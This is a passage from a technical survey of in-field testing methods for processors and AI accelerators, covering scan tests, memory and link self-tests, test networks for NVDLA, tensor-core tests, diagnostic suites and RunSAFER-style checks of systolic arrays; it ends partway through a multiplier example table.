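One core has 20,334 flip-flops in ten scan chains, and the full test set has 7,193 patterns. Storing the patterns, responses and masks takes about 52 megabytes, or 5 megabytes with modest compression. The eight cores are identical, so they share one copy.

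A full test of one core takes about 1.2 seconds when the test patterns are stored in flash memory: 1 second to fetch them and 0.2 seconds to scan. With a hard disk, the same test takes 26 to 34 seconds. These are worst-case estimates, in which the chip fetches each pattern only when it needs it. With flash, the controller could test all eight cores in about ten seconds, one at a time, while the other seven keep working.

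The usual figures for the overhead of CASP are 1 per cent of chip area, 1 per cent of power and 3 per cent of performance. They come from later work on the OpenSPARC T2, which also has eight cores, in Li's 2013 thesis, *Online self-test, diagnostics, and self-repair for robust system design*. For the same processor, *Robust System Design* (Mitra, Cho and colleagues, 2011) reports coverage of 99.2 per cent for stuck-at faults and 92.8 per cent for transition faults, with 200 megabytes of flash memory.

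The T2 work also covers the parts of the chip that all cores share, such as the controllers for caches and main memory. Stopping one of these for a test can make the whole system unresponsive, so the designers either let other hardware take over its work or added a small backup. A modified Linux scheduler also moved tasks away from cores under test, which removed any noticeable delay in interactive programs such as a web browser.

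In a talk also called *Robust System Design*, Li contrasts these overheads with those of older online tests. Some of the older tests reached only 70 per cent coverage, while others took 20 per cent more area or slowed the system by 30 per cent. The comparison comes from CASP's inventor, and the figures are for a server processor.

How well these tests carry over to AI accelerators depends on how the accelerator is divided up. Li and colleagues named GPUs as good candidates, including one from 2007 with 128 small processors. Taking one processor out of service for testing would reduce that chip's throughput by less than 1 per cent. A chip that does all its matrix multiplication in one large array could not multiply matrices while the array was being tested.

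### Stored-pattern tests in commercial chips

A 2025 Google paper by Mitra and colleagues lists NVIDIA's In-System Test, Intel's In-Field Scan and Amazon's Deterministic In-Fleet Scan Test as industrial versions of CASP or its derivatives. All three run scan tests in the field, but not all of them let the rest of the chip keep working during a test.

NVIDIA's test is the clearest example of such a system on an AI chip. The company's documentation, *IST*, describes it as part of DRIVE AGX, a computer for automated driving. The test runs when the driver switches the car on. Its controller takes over the entire main chip, so the test is offline, unlike CASP. NVIDIA reports coverage of more than 90 per cent, which it needs for certification at level B of the car industry's safety scale.

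NVIDIA's patent *In system test of chips in functional systems* explains the design in more detail. The main chip and a separate GPU each contain a test controller. Flash memory attached to the main chip stores the test patterns, and the GPU receives its share over the link that normally carries data between the two chips. Before the test, software sets the voltage and clock frequency and puts the chip's outputs into a safe state so they do not disturb other parts of the car. The chip's own temperature sensors are part of the circuit under test, so external sensors monitor for overheating. Afterward the system shuts down, and at the next start software reads the results and determines whether the chip may continue to operate.

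The controllers can run stored and pseudo-random patterns, and over-the-air updates can replace the stored ones. NVIDIA also mentions changing the test frequency as the product ages to look for marginal faults, which would suit the gradual slowing described in the previous section. Another of the company's patents, *On-chip execution of in-system test utilizing a generalized test image*, covers online as well as offline tests, but a patent is not evidence that a product works this way.

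Intel's In-Field Scan is a feature of Xeon server processors. These are general-purpose chips, although many of them manage the accelerators in AI servers.

*Deterministic in-fleet scan test for a cloud computing platform* (Trock, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2024) describes the design that Amazon tests as ultra-large and made of several chiplets (separate pieces of silicon in one package). This description would fit Amazon's Graviton server processors as well as its Trainium AI accelerators, so it does not establish that an accelerator has the test. The team built and measured the system in silicon, and it uses the same test hardware in the factory and in the data centre. They say the errors it targets usually turn out to be timing problems, which makes full-speed capture especially important.

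The Amazon design uses Streaming Scan Network, a Siemens technology that delivers test data to many parts of a chip over a shared network. This suits accelerators because they contain many identical cores. A business development manager at the test-equipment maker Advantest told Semiconductor Engineering that the chip can distribute one copy of the data to all its cores and compare the results itself, which avoids sending the same patterns 10,000 times.

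### Memory self-test

Scan chains do not reach the cells of large memories, and Li and colleagues left caches and register files out of their chains. Memories instead have a built-in self-test circuit that steps through the addresses, writes known values and checks what it reads back. This sequence is called a march algorithm because the test goes through the whole memory cell by cell, several times.

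March C− is a common example with six passes. The table shows it running on a memory with three one-bit cells, numbered 0 to 2. The memory has a coupling fault, in which a change in one cell disturbs another. Here, whenever cell 2 changes from 0 to 1, cell 0 also becomes 1.

| Pass | Order of cells | Steps at each cell | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Either | Write 0 | All cells hold 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 | Read 0, write 1 | No error |
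| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | Read 1, write 0 | No error |
| 4 | 2, 1, 0 | Read 0, write 1 | **Cell 0 reads 1** |
| 5 | 2, 1, 0 | Read 1, write 0 | No error |
| 6 | Either | Read 0 | No error |

Pass 2 misses the fault because cell 0 already holds 1 by the time cell 2 changes. In pass 4, the test changes cell 2 before it reaches cell 0, which turns cell 0 into a 1. The test then reads cell 0 and detects the fault because it expected a 0. A simpler test that always went upward could miss this fault. March C− also finds cells stuck at 1 in pass 2 and cells stuck at 0 in pass 3.

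The algorithm performs ten operations per cell, counting both reads and writes, so its duration is proportional to the size of the memory. At one operation per nanosecond, testing a million words takes about ten milliseconds. Real memories store many bits per word, and all bits of a word change together if the test writes only all-zero and all-one words. Engineers therefore repeat the test with mixed patterns such as 0101, which can expose a bit that disturbs its neighbour in the same word.

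A march test overwrites everything in the memory. An accelerator can reload its weights from main memory afterward, but it must save or finish with any partial results before the test starts. NVIDIA avoids the problem by testing memory at power-up or power-down. Its tests also cover faults specific to its own memory designs, such as collisions between two writes.

### Self-test of links between chips

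Large accelerators depend on thousands of connections to stacked memory and other chips. Boundary scan is a simple way to check these connections for breaks and short circuits, using scan cells placed at each chip's pins. One chip drives a pin to 0 and then to 1, and the test checks that every pin connected to it receives the same values. Boundary scan is usually much slower than normal traffic, so it can miss a cracked solder joint that still carries a slow signal.

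To test a link at full speed, the transmitter sends a pseudo-random sequence from the same kind of register that logic self-test uses. The receiver generates the same sequence and counts the received bits that differ from it. In a loopback test, a chip can instead check its circuits without a partner by sending data to itself. This test covers the wires outside the chip only if the data is sent back from the far end. Semiconductor Engineering describes tests of this kind for both stacked memory and fast links between processors.

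Such a test has to run long enough to catch rare errors. A line that carries 32 billion bits per second and gets one bit in a trillion wrong produces an error about every 31 seconds. The test must run for about 94 seconds without an error to establish with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no higher than this.

If a line fails, some links can switch to a spare, which engineers call lane repair. A manager at Siemens told the magazine that contacts between stacked chips can also deteriorate over time, so they need tests in service as well as in the factory. The test port that factory equipment uses is not available in a working system, but the chip can send test commands over one of its ordinary internal buses instead. Synopsys, which sells chip-design software, and the chip manufacturer TSMC built a two-chiplet demonstration system that supports testing and repair both at power-on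 and during use. They completed its design in late 2024.

### Using the array's own wiring as scan chains

A systolic array has thousands of identical processing elements, and adding ordinary scan chains to all of them increases area, power and test time. But patterns that test one element can test them all. In this approach, which Saeed and colleagues call C-testing, the number of patterns stays constant regardless of the array's size.

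Some versions still add scan hardware to each element. One tests alternate elements in a checkerboard pattern, using their neighbours' registers to supply inputs and hold results. Another sends the same test inputs to a group of elements and compares their responses. This method needs no stored expected responses, but it relies on most of the elements working correctly.

Zero-overhead scan and STRAIT reuse connections that the array already has. In a weight-stationary array, the paths for inputs, weights and partial sums work like shift registers, so they can carry test values in and results out. The accumulators below the array store the results for comparison.

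Every element on the path for partial sums has an adder, which would normally change the test values. Zero-overhead scan avoids this by setting all the weights to zero, so each element adds zero to the sum it receives and passes it on unchanged. If the test sends 1010 down the right-hand column of the two-by-two array, a sound array delivers 1010 at the bottom, while the array with the stuck bit delivers 1110. The opposite pattern, 0101, would not reveal this fault, because the bit worth 4 should be 1 anyway, but it would reveal the same bit stuck at 0. With zero weights the multipliers always produce zero, so testing them fully requires other weights.

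STRAIT instead adds a multiplexer to each element. During a test, the multiplexer lets the partial sum bypass the adder and enter the next register, whatever the weight is. Vacca and colleagues review both methods in their paper on *RunSAFER* and say that each needs only about twelve patterns. They report that zero-overhead scan detects all stuck-at faults and adds no hardware to the array. They call STRAIT's extra hardware minimal, although a 256 by 256 array with 32-bit sums would need about 2.1 million one-bit multiplexers.

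The name "zero-overhead" refers only to the array itself. Vacca and colleagues point out that some logic must still supply the patterns and check the results, and that the original work on zero-overhead scan does not estimate the overhead of this logic. The method also assumes that the accumulators work correctly, so a defective one could make a sound column appear faulty.

Both methods must interrupt inference, the normal running of a trained network. The test values occupy the same registers as the network's weights, inputs and partial sums, so the array has to reload the weights after the test. The interruption can be short. Vacca and colleagues put the time penalty of zero-overhead scan at three times the array's size, which would be 768 cycles for a 256 by 256 array. Even if each of the twelve patterns took that long, the whole test would take 9,216 cycles, or about nine microseconds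 at one gigahertz.

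## Functional tests run as neural networks

Scan tests in service need test hardware that still works outside the factory, and not every accelerator has it. Without it, a test has to be an ordinary program, which for an inference accelerator means a neural network. In *Resilient Deep Learning Accelerators*, Yi He (2023) builds small networks solely to test the chip. The chip runs them, and software compares the outputs with stored correct ones.

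The thesis applies the method to NVDLA, NVIDIA's open-source accelerator design. In each cycle, each of NVDLA's 16 multiply-accumulate units multiplies 64 inputs by 64 weights and adds up the products. All 16 units receive the same inputs, but each has its own weights and computes a different output channel (one of the layer's sets of outputs). An accumulator adds up the results from several cycles, and further units apply the remaining steps of the layer. NVDLA sends inputs to all units at once instead of passing them between neighbours as a systolic array does, but its data also move in a fixed order.

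Compute units, such as multipliers and adders, change the data, while control units only fetch and route them. The two need different tests because data flow straight through a compute unit, so a pattern-generation program can easily analyse the unit. A control unit's behaviour depends on what it did in many earlier cycles, and the same program would find few useful patterns for it.

### From a test pattern to a network layer

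To test a compute unit, Yi He first uses a pattern-generation program to find input values that expose faults in the unit's circuit. Because the unit's inputs are deep inside the chip, Yi He then works backward through the accelerator's dataflow, the fixed order in which it moves data, to find a layer that delivers the values to those inputs.

Suppose a small version of NVDLA has two units that each multiply two pairs of numbers and add the products. The test should detect the same kind of fault as in the first section, a bit worth 4 that is stuck at 1, this time in a unit's first product. The program might reuse that example's inputs (5, 6) and weights (2, 4), for which a working unit returns 34 and a faulty one returns 38.

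The matching layer has inputs 5 and 6 and two output channels, both with weights 2 and 4. The accelerator sends the inputs to both units and one channel's weights to each, so both units receive the test pattern in the same cycle. Both outputs should be 34. If the chip returns 34 and 38, the second unit is faulty. On the real NVDLA, each layer has 64 inputs and 16 identical sets of 64 weights. The stuck-at test of these units takes 5,802 such layers, one per pattern.

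Detecting a transition fault requires two patterns in successive cycles, but NVDLA's dataflow keeps each set of weights for 16 cycles, although the inputs can change every cycle. The test layer therefore delivers the first pattern in cycle 16 and the second in cycle 17, when the weights change. All the other inputs are zero, so nothing else adds to the result of cycle 17. The 3,010 transition patterns for these units take 0.39 milliseconds, compared with about 0.1 milliseconds if the weights could change every cycle.

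The accumulator is harder to reach because its inputs come from the multiply-accumulate units, which must first produce the right sums. The method writes each sum as powers of two and gives each power its own input and weight. To produce 13 (8 + 4 + 1), for example, the layer uses three inputs of 1 with the weights 8, 4 and 1, and sets the rest to zero. A number in NVDLA's format here has at most 39 such terms, so 64 input-weight pairs are enough. The method skips some extremely large values, which are very unlikely to occur in real networks.

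To test the units after the accumulator, the chip runs a dummy network of zeros while software writes the test values directly into the accumulator's output buffer. Yi He assumes that the chip's debug features allow this. The method needs no added test hardware, but it relies on software access to internal buffers, which some chips may not offer.

### Testing the control logic

A fault in the control logic can make the chip hang, use the wrong number format, perform the wrong optional steps, produce an output of the wrong size, or fetch the wrong data. The first four are fairly easy to detect. For example, to check the size of the output, the test first fills the output memory with zeros and then uses data whose correct results are all non-zero, so a missing result shows up as a zero.

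Wrong data are harder to detect because they can produce the right answer by coincidence. The weights 2 and 4 in the example above give 34 for the inputs (5, 6). If the control logic fetched 5 and 1.5 instead, the result would also be 34. A second test with the inputs (10, 12) would not help, because both pairs of weights give 68. The inputs (7, 8) expose the fault, since the correct weights give 46 and the wrong ones give 47.

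The inputs (10, 12) add no information because they are just twice (5, 6). A set of vectors is linearly independent if none of them can be made by scaling and adding the others. Suppose that each output of a layer depends on *n* weights. Yi He requires the test inputs to be non-zero and requires every output to belong to a group of *n* outputs whose input vectors are linearly independent. If all the outputs are then correct, the hardware must have used the correct weights. The proof has four steps:

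1. Treat the *n* weights that the hardware actually used as unknowns.
2. Each output gives one equation, in which the known inputs multiplied by the unknown weights add up to the observed result.
3. Because the input vectors are linearly independent, the *n* equations have exactly one solution.
4. The correct weights solve the equations whenever all the outputs are correct, so they must be that solution.

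A fault that delivers wrong weights must therefore change at least one output. By the same argument, *n* linearly independent sets of weights reveal whether the hardware used the wrong inputs. A layer with fewer than *n* output channels has to run several times with different weights.

The proof also requires an invertible activation function (the function that a layer applies to each sum), so that each output corresponds to only one sum. ReLU, a common activation function, is not invertible because it turns every negative sum into zero, so the tests use only positive inputs and weights. Suitable values are easy to find: random values met the condition in all 100 trials with the largest layers of two image networks.

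The guarantee covers any number of simultaneous faults, as long as they affect only the control of weights or only the control of inputs. The proof also assumes that the wrong weights are the same for every output in the group and that arithmetic is exact. A fault that fetched different wrong weights for each output could in principle escape detection, as could an error small enough to disappear when the chip rounds the result.

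These control tests protect only the networks currently deployed, because they use layers with the same dimensions and settings as those networks. For example, a counter may have a bit stuck at 0 that is used only by layers with more than 1,024 channels. An accelerator with this fault would pass tests based on smaller layers and run those networks correctly. If the owner later installed a network with larger layers, the fault could corrupt its results, so that network would need new tests. This limitation is acceptable in a car that runs one or a few fixed networks, which is the case Yi He has in mind, but less so in a data centre, where customers bring their own networks.

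### How much the NVDLA tests detect

The thesis gives the following results for the compute units.

| Compute hardware | Modelled faults of each type | Stuck-at faults detected | Transition faults detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply-accumulate units | 9,187,872 | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| Accumulator | 286,272 | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Activation and other output steps | 625,662 | 99.9% | 95.1% |
| Pooling (taking the largest of several values) | 1,944 | 100% | 100% |
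| All compute units | 10,101,750 | 99.8% | 98.8% |

The text of the thesis gives an overall stuck-at figure of 99.9 per cent, but the separate figures average 99.8 per cent. These percentages count only functionally detectable faults, which are those that some program could detect. They exclude, for example, faults on signals that never change in normal use. Without this adjustment, the pattern-generation program's own coverage figures are 99.6 per cent for stuck-at faults and 98.5 per cent for transition faults.

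Leaving out faults that no program can reveal makes sense for a test in service, because those faults should not affect the chip's results either. But even at 98.8 per cent coverage, the test misses about 120,000 detectable transition faults.

Yi He reports 100 per cent fault coverage for the control units. This figure comes from a proof, not from counting detected faults, and applies only to control faults that can affect the deployed network and that meet the proof's conditions. For the whole design, the reported coverage is above 99.9 per cent for stuck-at faults and above 99.0 per cent for transition faults. Random test programs detected less than 80 per cent of faults.

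A complete test takes at most 17.28 milliseconds at a clock speed of 2.5 gigahertz. Testing the control units takes most of this time, so the total depends on the network.

| Deployed network | Compute-unit tests (transition faults) | Control-unit tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet B2 | 0.44 ms | 1.13 ms | 1.57 ms |
| GoogLeNet | 0.44 ms | 1.92 ms | 2.36 ms |
| YOLOv3 | 0.44 ms | 10.37 ms | 10.81 ms |
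| DenseNet | 0.44 ms | 16.84 ms | 17.28 ms |

The tests need up to about 640 megabytes of storage, including 56 megabytes for the compute-unit tests. The compute-unit coverage figure comes from analysing each unit separately in design software, so it is accurate only if the test layers deliver exactly the intended patterns.

### Matrix tests for tensor cores

A GPU's tensor cores multiply small matrices, so an ordinary matrix multiplication can test them. In *A Structured Method to Generate Self-Test Libraries for Tensor Cores*, Limas Sierra, Guerrero Balaguera and colleagues (2025) test the dot-product units that do this arithmetic. Each unit multiplies four pairs of numbers, then sums the products and a ninth number. To apply a test pattern, the software puts four numbers in a row of one matrix, four in a column of another, and the ninth in a third matrix that the GPU adds to the product.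 The result appears at one known position in the output.

Moving the pattern to another position sends it to a different unit. The software also starts one block of work for each of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the clusters of cores that contain the tensor cores. The software does not need a map of which unit computes which position.

NVIDIA does not publish the circuit of its tensor cores, so Limas Sierra and colleagues generated their patterns from an open-source dot-product unit. Their 559 patterns detected 97.35 per cent of the testable stuck-at faults in that unit. They excluded 6,628 of 88,880 faults because these could never cause a failure in operation. Including them would lower the figure to about 90 per cent.

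They also tried sets of 1,000 random patterns. Patterns of numbers between −1 and 1, typical of neural networks, detected 80.0 per cent of the testable faults. Patterns drawn from the whole floating-point range detected 82.2 per cent, because they exercised more of the exponent and overflow logic. Random tests reached about 80 per cent both here and on NVDLA, although the circuits and fault lists differ.

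The generated test ran on a GeForce RTX 3060 Ti, a consumer GPU, as 280 matrix multiplications of about 134,000 clock cycles each. The paper gives a time of 96 milliseconds per multiplication, but at this GPU's clock speed of about 1.4 gigahertz it should be 96 microseconds, so the whole set would take about 27 milliseconds. Checking the results added 21 per cent to the number of instructions in an ordinary multiplication.

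This run confirmed that the GPU executed the intended instructions, since a compiler can reorder or remove parts of a test program. It did not measure how many faults the test would detect in NVIDIA's own circuit, which may be built quite differently from the stand-in.

Saurabh Hukerikar and Nirmal Saxena of NVIDIA used detailed knowledge of the internal design in their 2022 work on runtime diagnostics for tensor cores. According to Limas Sierra and colleagues, their method applied structured sequences called universal test patterns in three number formats and detected more than 92 per cent of stuck-at faults. The two groups used different circuits and fault lists, so the higher percentage does not mean a better test. A GPU's owner could not have developed the NVIDIA method without access to the design.

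In a larger study, *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (May 2026), Tung, Huang and colleagues, including Hukerikar and Saxena, simulated stuck-at faults in a detailed model of a data-centre GPU, reduced to two streaming multiprocessors. They ran 63 small programs, mostly additions and multiplications, on random numbers, universal test patterns and sequences from a linear-feedback shift register. For one typical program, a check found that its data could reach only 1,507 of 6,925 sampled fault locations, so a useful test suite needs many different programs.

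The study's aim was to find out what wrong results look like, which also matters for how a test checks its outputs:

- **Zeros** made up 51 per cent of the wrong values. Many came from control faults that stopped a computation and left the output memory at its initial zeros. A test whose correct answer is zero would miss these faults.
- **Infinities and "not a number" values** made up only 1 per cent. A test that looked for nothing else would miss almost all the errors.
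- **Other wrong numbers** made up 48 per cent. Their low-order bits were wrong more often than their high-order bits, so a test that allowed for small rounding differences could accept a wrong result.

The safest check is therefore to compare every bit of the result with a non-zero expected value. Limas Sierra and colleagues compare every bit, and the NVDLA control tests use non-zero results. An exact comparison requires the GPU to add the numbers in the same order every time, because the order affects rounding.

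Researchers have written similar tests for other parts of a GPU, with reported stuck-at coverage of up to 90 per cent for the units that compute functions such as sines and square roots. Another approach feeds specially prepared images to image-recognition networks running on GPUs and reaches up to 95 per cent coverage in units such as floating-point multipliers.

### Diagnostic suites and stress programs

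Most GPU owners rely on the vendor's tests instead of writing their own. NVIDIA's *DCGM Diagnostics* is a set of programs for checking whether a cluster is ready to start a job. The settings in NVIDIA's *Diagnostic Plugin* include the number format and how far a GPU's throughput, clock speed and power may fall below the average of the GPUs in the same machine. These limits can identify a GPU that is slow or short of power, but not one that computes wrong results at full speed. On GPUs older than the Blackwell generation, the default settings do not enable the tensor cores, so a user who wants to test them should change the settings.

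The suite's most thorough level includes a memory test. One part changes a single bit at a time and checks whether the change ends up at the wrong address, which would suggest a faulty address wire. NVIDIA says this part takes about three seconds on an A100 GPU with 40 gigabytes of memory.

According to its guide, an earlier version of the suite was not meant for comprehensive hardware diagnosis, for which NVIDIA refers users to a separate tool, Field Diagnostics. NVIDIA's *HW Field Diag* (2023), the tool's manual, describes a pass or fail result and a binary log for the company's engineers. The owner cannot tell from a pass alone which faults the test could have found.

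Meta checks AMD GPUs for silent data corruption by repeating steps of a real model and comparing checksums of the results, both during training and when it qualifies new machines. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), which describes Meta's AI training on these GPUs, reports that this check caught more than twice as much corruption as the vendor's field-health tool. Meta gives only the ratio, so the share of defective machines that both checks missed is unknown.

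Data centres also run stress programs, which keep the hardware busy for a long time and check the results. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes taking over an entire cluster for stress tests as a common way to diagnose failures in large training jobs. At Google, the main in-field tests are system-level tests that can run for several hours. Some run random instructions, and others use fuzzing, in which software generates many unusual inputs. Mitra and colleagues distinguish these from functional tests of an accelerator, which may run work that fits on one chip. A system-level test may train or run a model across several chips, so it also exercises the links between them. However, it may be unclear which chip caused a wrong result.

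### When a long test only seems complete

Google's experience led Mitra and colleagues to doubt that program-based tests are thorough. Its long tests often found fewer and fewer bad chips over time, which suggested that few were left, but further system-level testing then uncovered many more.

A falling detection rate can be misleading because a fixed set of test programs can find only the defects it activates. For example, 50 of an operator's 10,000 chips may be defective, but the programs may be able to expose only 30 of them. The tests might find 20 in the first month, 8 in the second, 2 in the third and none after that. The operator could conclude that the problem is solved, although 20 defective chips are still in service. Running the same programs for longer might find a few intermittent faults, but finding the rest requires different programs or test conditions.

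A more principled generator would start from a list of possible faults and record which of them each program detects. The operator could then see which parts of the chip still lacked a test, instead of guessing from the detection rate. The generator would also have to choose the voltage, clock speed and temperature for each test, since Mitra and colleagues say the effect of these conditions on system-level tests is poorly understood. They suggest accelerators are a good place to develop such methods, starting with thorough functional tests for systolic arrays and accurate models of the errors that defects cause.

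The NVDLA method already provides the list of faults and the programs to detect them, but it covers only stuck-at and transition faults and does not specify a voltage or temperature. Random programs can still be useful alongside generated ones because they may expose a defect that is not on the list. A good trial would run generated tests on chips that had passed the long system-level tests and count how many of those chips were found to be defective. Neither the NVDLA study nor the two recent tensor-core studies includes such a trial.

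## Tests that reuse the weights already loaded

The NVDLA tests use their own weights, so the accelerator has to replace the application's weights and reload them afterward. A test can instead leave the application's weights in the array and change only the inputs. This kind of test takes three or four clock cycles, which is short enough to run on every tile. However, it is limited to the weights already loaded, so it may miss faults that other weights would expose.

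RunSAFER, which Vacca and colleagues published in 2023, applies this idea to weight-stationary arrays.

### A weight sum and its complement

The first test pattern feeds a 1 into every row of the array. Each element multiplies its weight by 1, so each column outputs the sum of its weights, *S*. The second pattern feeds −1 into every row and replaces the usual 0 at the sum input at the top of each column with −1. Each column then outputs −*S* − 1.

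In two's complement, the usual binary format for signed integers, inverting every bit of *S* gives −*S* − 1. A fault-free column therefore outputs a number and then its bitwise complement, whatever weights it holds.

Vacca and colleagues give the example of a column with the weights 2, −9 and 4. The first pattern gives −3, which is 11111101 in binary, or FD in hexadecimal. The second gives −2 + 9 − 4 − 1 = 2, which is 00000010, or 02.

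The partial sums inside the column are complementary too. From top to bottom, they are 2, −7 and −3 in the first pattern, and −3, 6 and 2 in the second. Each partial-sum wire therefore carries a 0 in one pattern and a 1 in the other, so a stuck wire is wrong in exactly one of them. The elements below only add to the sum, so the error reaches the bottom of the column.

Testing the input wires requires a third pattern. In 8 bits, 1 is 00000001 and −1 is 11111111, so the lowest bit is 1 in both, and the first two patterns will not reveal a lowest bit stuck at 1. The third pattern feeds 0 into every row, and a sound column outputs 0. If the lowest input bit in the second row is stuck at 1, the example column outputs −9.

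### What the errors reveal

The accumulators below the array check each column by subtracting the expected sum from the first result and adding it to the second. A fault-free column gives 0 and then −1 (00 and FF in hexadecimal). The table shows the example column with three different faults.

| Condition | Column outputs | After comparison | Complementary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | FD, 02 | 00, FF | Both pairs |
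| Weight −9 has become −25 | ED, 12 | F0, 0F | Both pairs, but the values are wrong |
| Output bit worth 4 stuck at 1 | FD, 06 | 00, 03 | Neither pair |
| Accumulator bit worth 16 stuck at 1 | FD, 02 | 10, FF | Only the column outputs |

A wrong weight leaves the outputs complementary because both patterns use the same wrong value. The output bit worth 4, which is stuck at 1, has no effect in the first pattern, where it should be 1 anyway, but it turns 02 into 06 in the second. If the column outputs are correct and the comparison still fails, the accumulator is faulty.

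Vacca and colleagues interpret the second row of the table as a flipped bit in a weight, not a stuck-at fault. But a stuck bit in the weight register would look the same, because it also holds one wrong value through both patterns. Repeating the test after reloading the weights would distinguish the two, because reloading would correct only a flipped bit.

A faulty input spreads to the right, so it usually produces errors in several neighbouring columns, starting at the column with the fault. The test cannot identify the faulty row, because every row receives the same number. *FLARE* (Venkatasubramanian, Wan and Cadambe, 2026) gives each row a different number to identify the row.

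### Where the expected sum comes from

RunSAFER calculates the expected sum while the weights are loading. The weights go to the accumulators as well as the array, and the accumulators add them up. The accumulators may still be in use for the previous tile, so the prototype splits each 48-bit accumulator into 32 bits for ordinary results and 15 bits for the weight sum, with a zero bit between them to catch any carry.

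Fifteen bits can hold the sum of any 128 weights of 8 bits each. That is plenty for the prototype's 14 rows, but the sum of 256 large weights could overflow 15 bits. Vacca and colleagues suggest using separate adders in such cases, or testing only when the accumulators have no results to add up.

The test checks the array but not the memory, because the expected sum comes from the same weights that enter the array. If a weight is already wrong when it leaves memory, both sums change equally and the test passes.

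Vacca and colleagues built the prototype on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose configuration memory determines its circuit. They corrupted this memory in 20,000 ways, one at a time, while the chip ran two networks that recognise handwritten digits. The test detected 94.6 per cent of these faults on average. Corrupting the memory can connect, disconnect or alter parts of the circuit, so the faults include other kinds besides stuck-at faults.

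In a separate simulation, RunSAFER detected all stuck-at faults at the inputs and outputs of the multiply-accumulate units. This agrees with the argument about complementary sums, but it doesn't show whether RunSAFER detects faults in the gates inside the units. RunSAFER adds an estimated 0.31 per cent to the area of a 256 by 256 array, compared with 5.25 per cent for STRAIT, the scan method that adds a multiplexer to each element.

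### Four vectors for sparse arrays

Many networks still work well after most of their smaller weights are set to zero. Some accelerators take advantage of this by allowing at most two non-zero weights in every block of four. Each processing element stores two weights and, for each weight, an index giving its position in the block. It receives four inputs at a time, and multiplexers use the indexes to pick the two it needs. If an index is wrong, the element multiplies a correct weight by the wrong input.

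The 2025 test by Peltekis and colleagues extends RunSAFER to such arrays with four vectors:

1. All inputs are 1, which gives the weight sum.
2. All inputs are −1, with −1 in the sum input at the top, which gives the complement.
3. Each block of inputs is 1, 2, 3, 4, which checks the indexes.
4. The inputs are again 1, 2, 3, 4, but extra gates override the indexes to check the input registers.

Suppose a block of weights is 5, 0, −2, 0. The element stores 5 with position 1 and −2 with position 3. The first vector gives 5 − 2 = 3, and the third gives 5×1 − 2×3 = −1. If a faulty index makes the element multiply −2 by input 4 instead of input 3, the first vector still gives 3, because all its inputs are equal. The third gives 5×1 − 2×4 = −3 instead of −1, which exposes the fault.

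The fourth vector is needed because a wrong input may pass through several columns before any element uses it. During this test, the extra gates make every element in the first column use input 1, every element in the second column use input 2, and so on, starting again at input 1 in the fifth column. A fault in the register for input 2 causes errors in every fourth column, such as columns 2 and 6. The position of the first error narrows the fault to four columns.

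The four vectors can't detect a stuck-at-1 fault in the lowest bit of the first or third input in each block, where that bit is always 1 because the inputs are always odd (1, −1 or 3). Adding RunSAFER's all-zero pattern would close this small gap and take one more cycle.

Peltekis and colleagues designed an 8 by 8 array with 16-bit inputs and weights and 32-bit sums. They simulated every stuck-at fault in its gates, one at a time, while the array ran three image-recognition networks.

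| Network | Coverage levelled off after | Final fault coverage |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 5 of 13 layers | 94.1% |
| ResNet50 | 7 of 49 layers | 94.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 2 of 120 layers | 94.3% |

These figures count a fault as detected if any test during the whole run exposed it. Coverage was only 88.7 per cent after the first layer of ResNet50, which already included many tiles, and it rose because each new tile had different weights. A test on a single tile therefore detects less than 94 per cent of faults, but the paper does not give the exact figure.

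Testing every tile increased the networks' running time by 0.5 to 2 per cent, and the added hardware took up 3 per cent of the array's area.

### The cost per tile

The cost of the test depends on how much work the array does with each tile. Suppose *m* input vectors pass through a tile, one per cycle, and the test adds *k* cycles. The tile then takes *m* + *k* cycles, and the share of time spent on testing is

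*k* / (*m* + *k*)

| Input vectors per tile (*m*) | Three test cycles | Four test cycles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 27.3% | 33.3% |
| 64 | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| 196 | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 2,888 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

With *m* = 8, four test cycles take up a third of the array's time and make the tile take 50 per cent longer. With *m* = 256, the tile takes only 1.6 per cent longer. The formula does not include the array's size because the test vectors follow one another through the array as ordinary inputs do.

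The values of 64 and 2,888 come from *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), which measured Google's first TPU on six of the company's own networks. They are the fewest and most times the chip used each weight before replacing it. The highest value came from a network of convolution layers that processed only eight inputs at a time. Convolution layers apply the same weights at many positions in each input, so *m* can be large even when the batch is small. In a fully connected layer, *m* is the number of inputs in the batch.

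The formula assumes that the array always has work to do and that the next tile loads in the background. Otherwise the test cycles take up a smaller share of the time. An 8 by 8 array that loads its weights between tiles needs 30 cycles for eight input vectors, by the formula in the first section, so four test cycles would take up 12 per cent of the time instead of 33.

Unless Google's chip used each weight about 1,350 times, the delivery of weights from memory, rather than arithmetic, limited its speed. The array was then often idle until more weights arrived, and a test could run in that time with almost no slowdown.

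### Does a pass guarantee the current tile?

Peltekis and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot reach every fault, but they argue that a pass shows "with very high certainty" that the array will process the current tile correctly. The next tile needs its own test.

The argument works well for weight registers. A stuck bit has no effect if the loaded weight already has that value in that position, so the test passes and the register causes no errors in the tile's results. If the next weight has the other value there, the next test will detect the fault. The stuck wires in the earlier examples are also certain to show up if there is only one fault. Two faults in the same column could cancel out in the test, for example if one weight is 16 too high and another is 16 too low. Real inputs would usually differ between the two rows, so the errors would no longer cancel.

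The argument is weaker for multipliers, where Peltekis and colleagues found the vast majority of the undetected faults. They note that every path inside an element leads to its output register, so an error in the multiplier should be visible there. But the test detects a fault only if its inputs make the fault produce an error. Although the weight stays the same for the whole tile, the real inputs take many values that the test never uses, and some of these may trigger a fault that the test missed.

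This can go wrong in a simple multiplier, which works like long multiplication on paper, with one row for each bit of the input. If the weight is 5, the first three rows add 5, 10 and 20, each only if the matching input bit is 1. Suppose the bit worth 8 is stuck at 0 in the sum after the third row.

| Input | Sum after three rows | In binary | Effect of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (test) | 5 | 000101 | None |
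| −1 (test) | 5 + 10 + 20 = 35 | 100011 | None |
| 0 (test) | 0 | 000000 | None |
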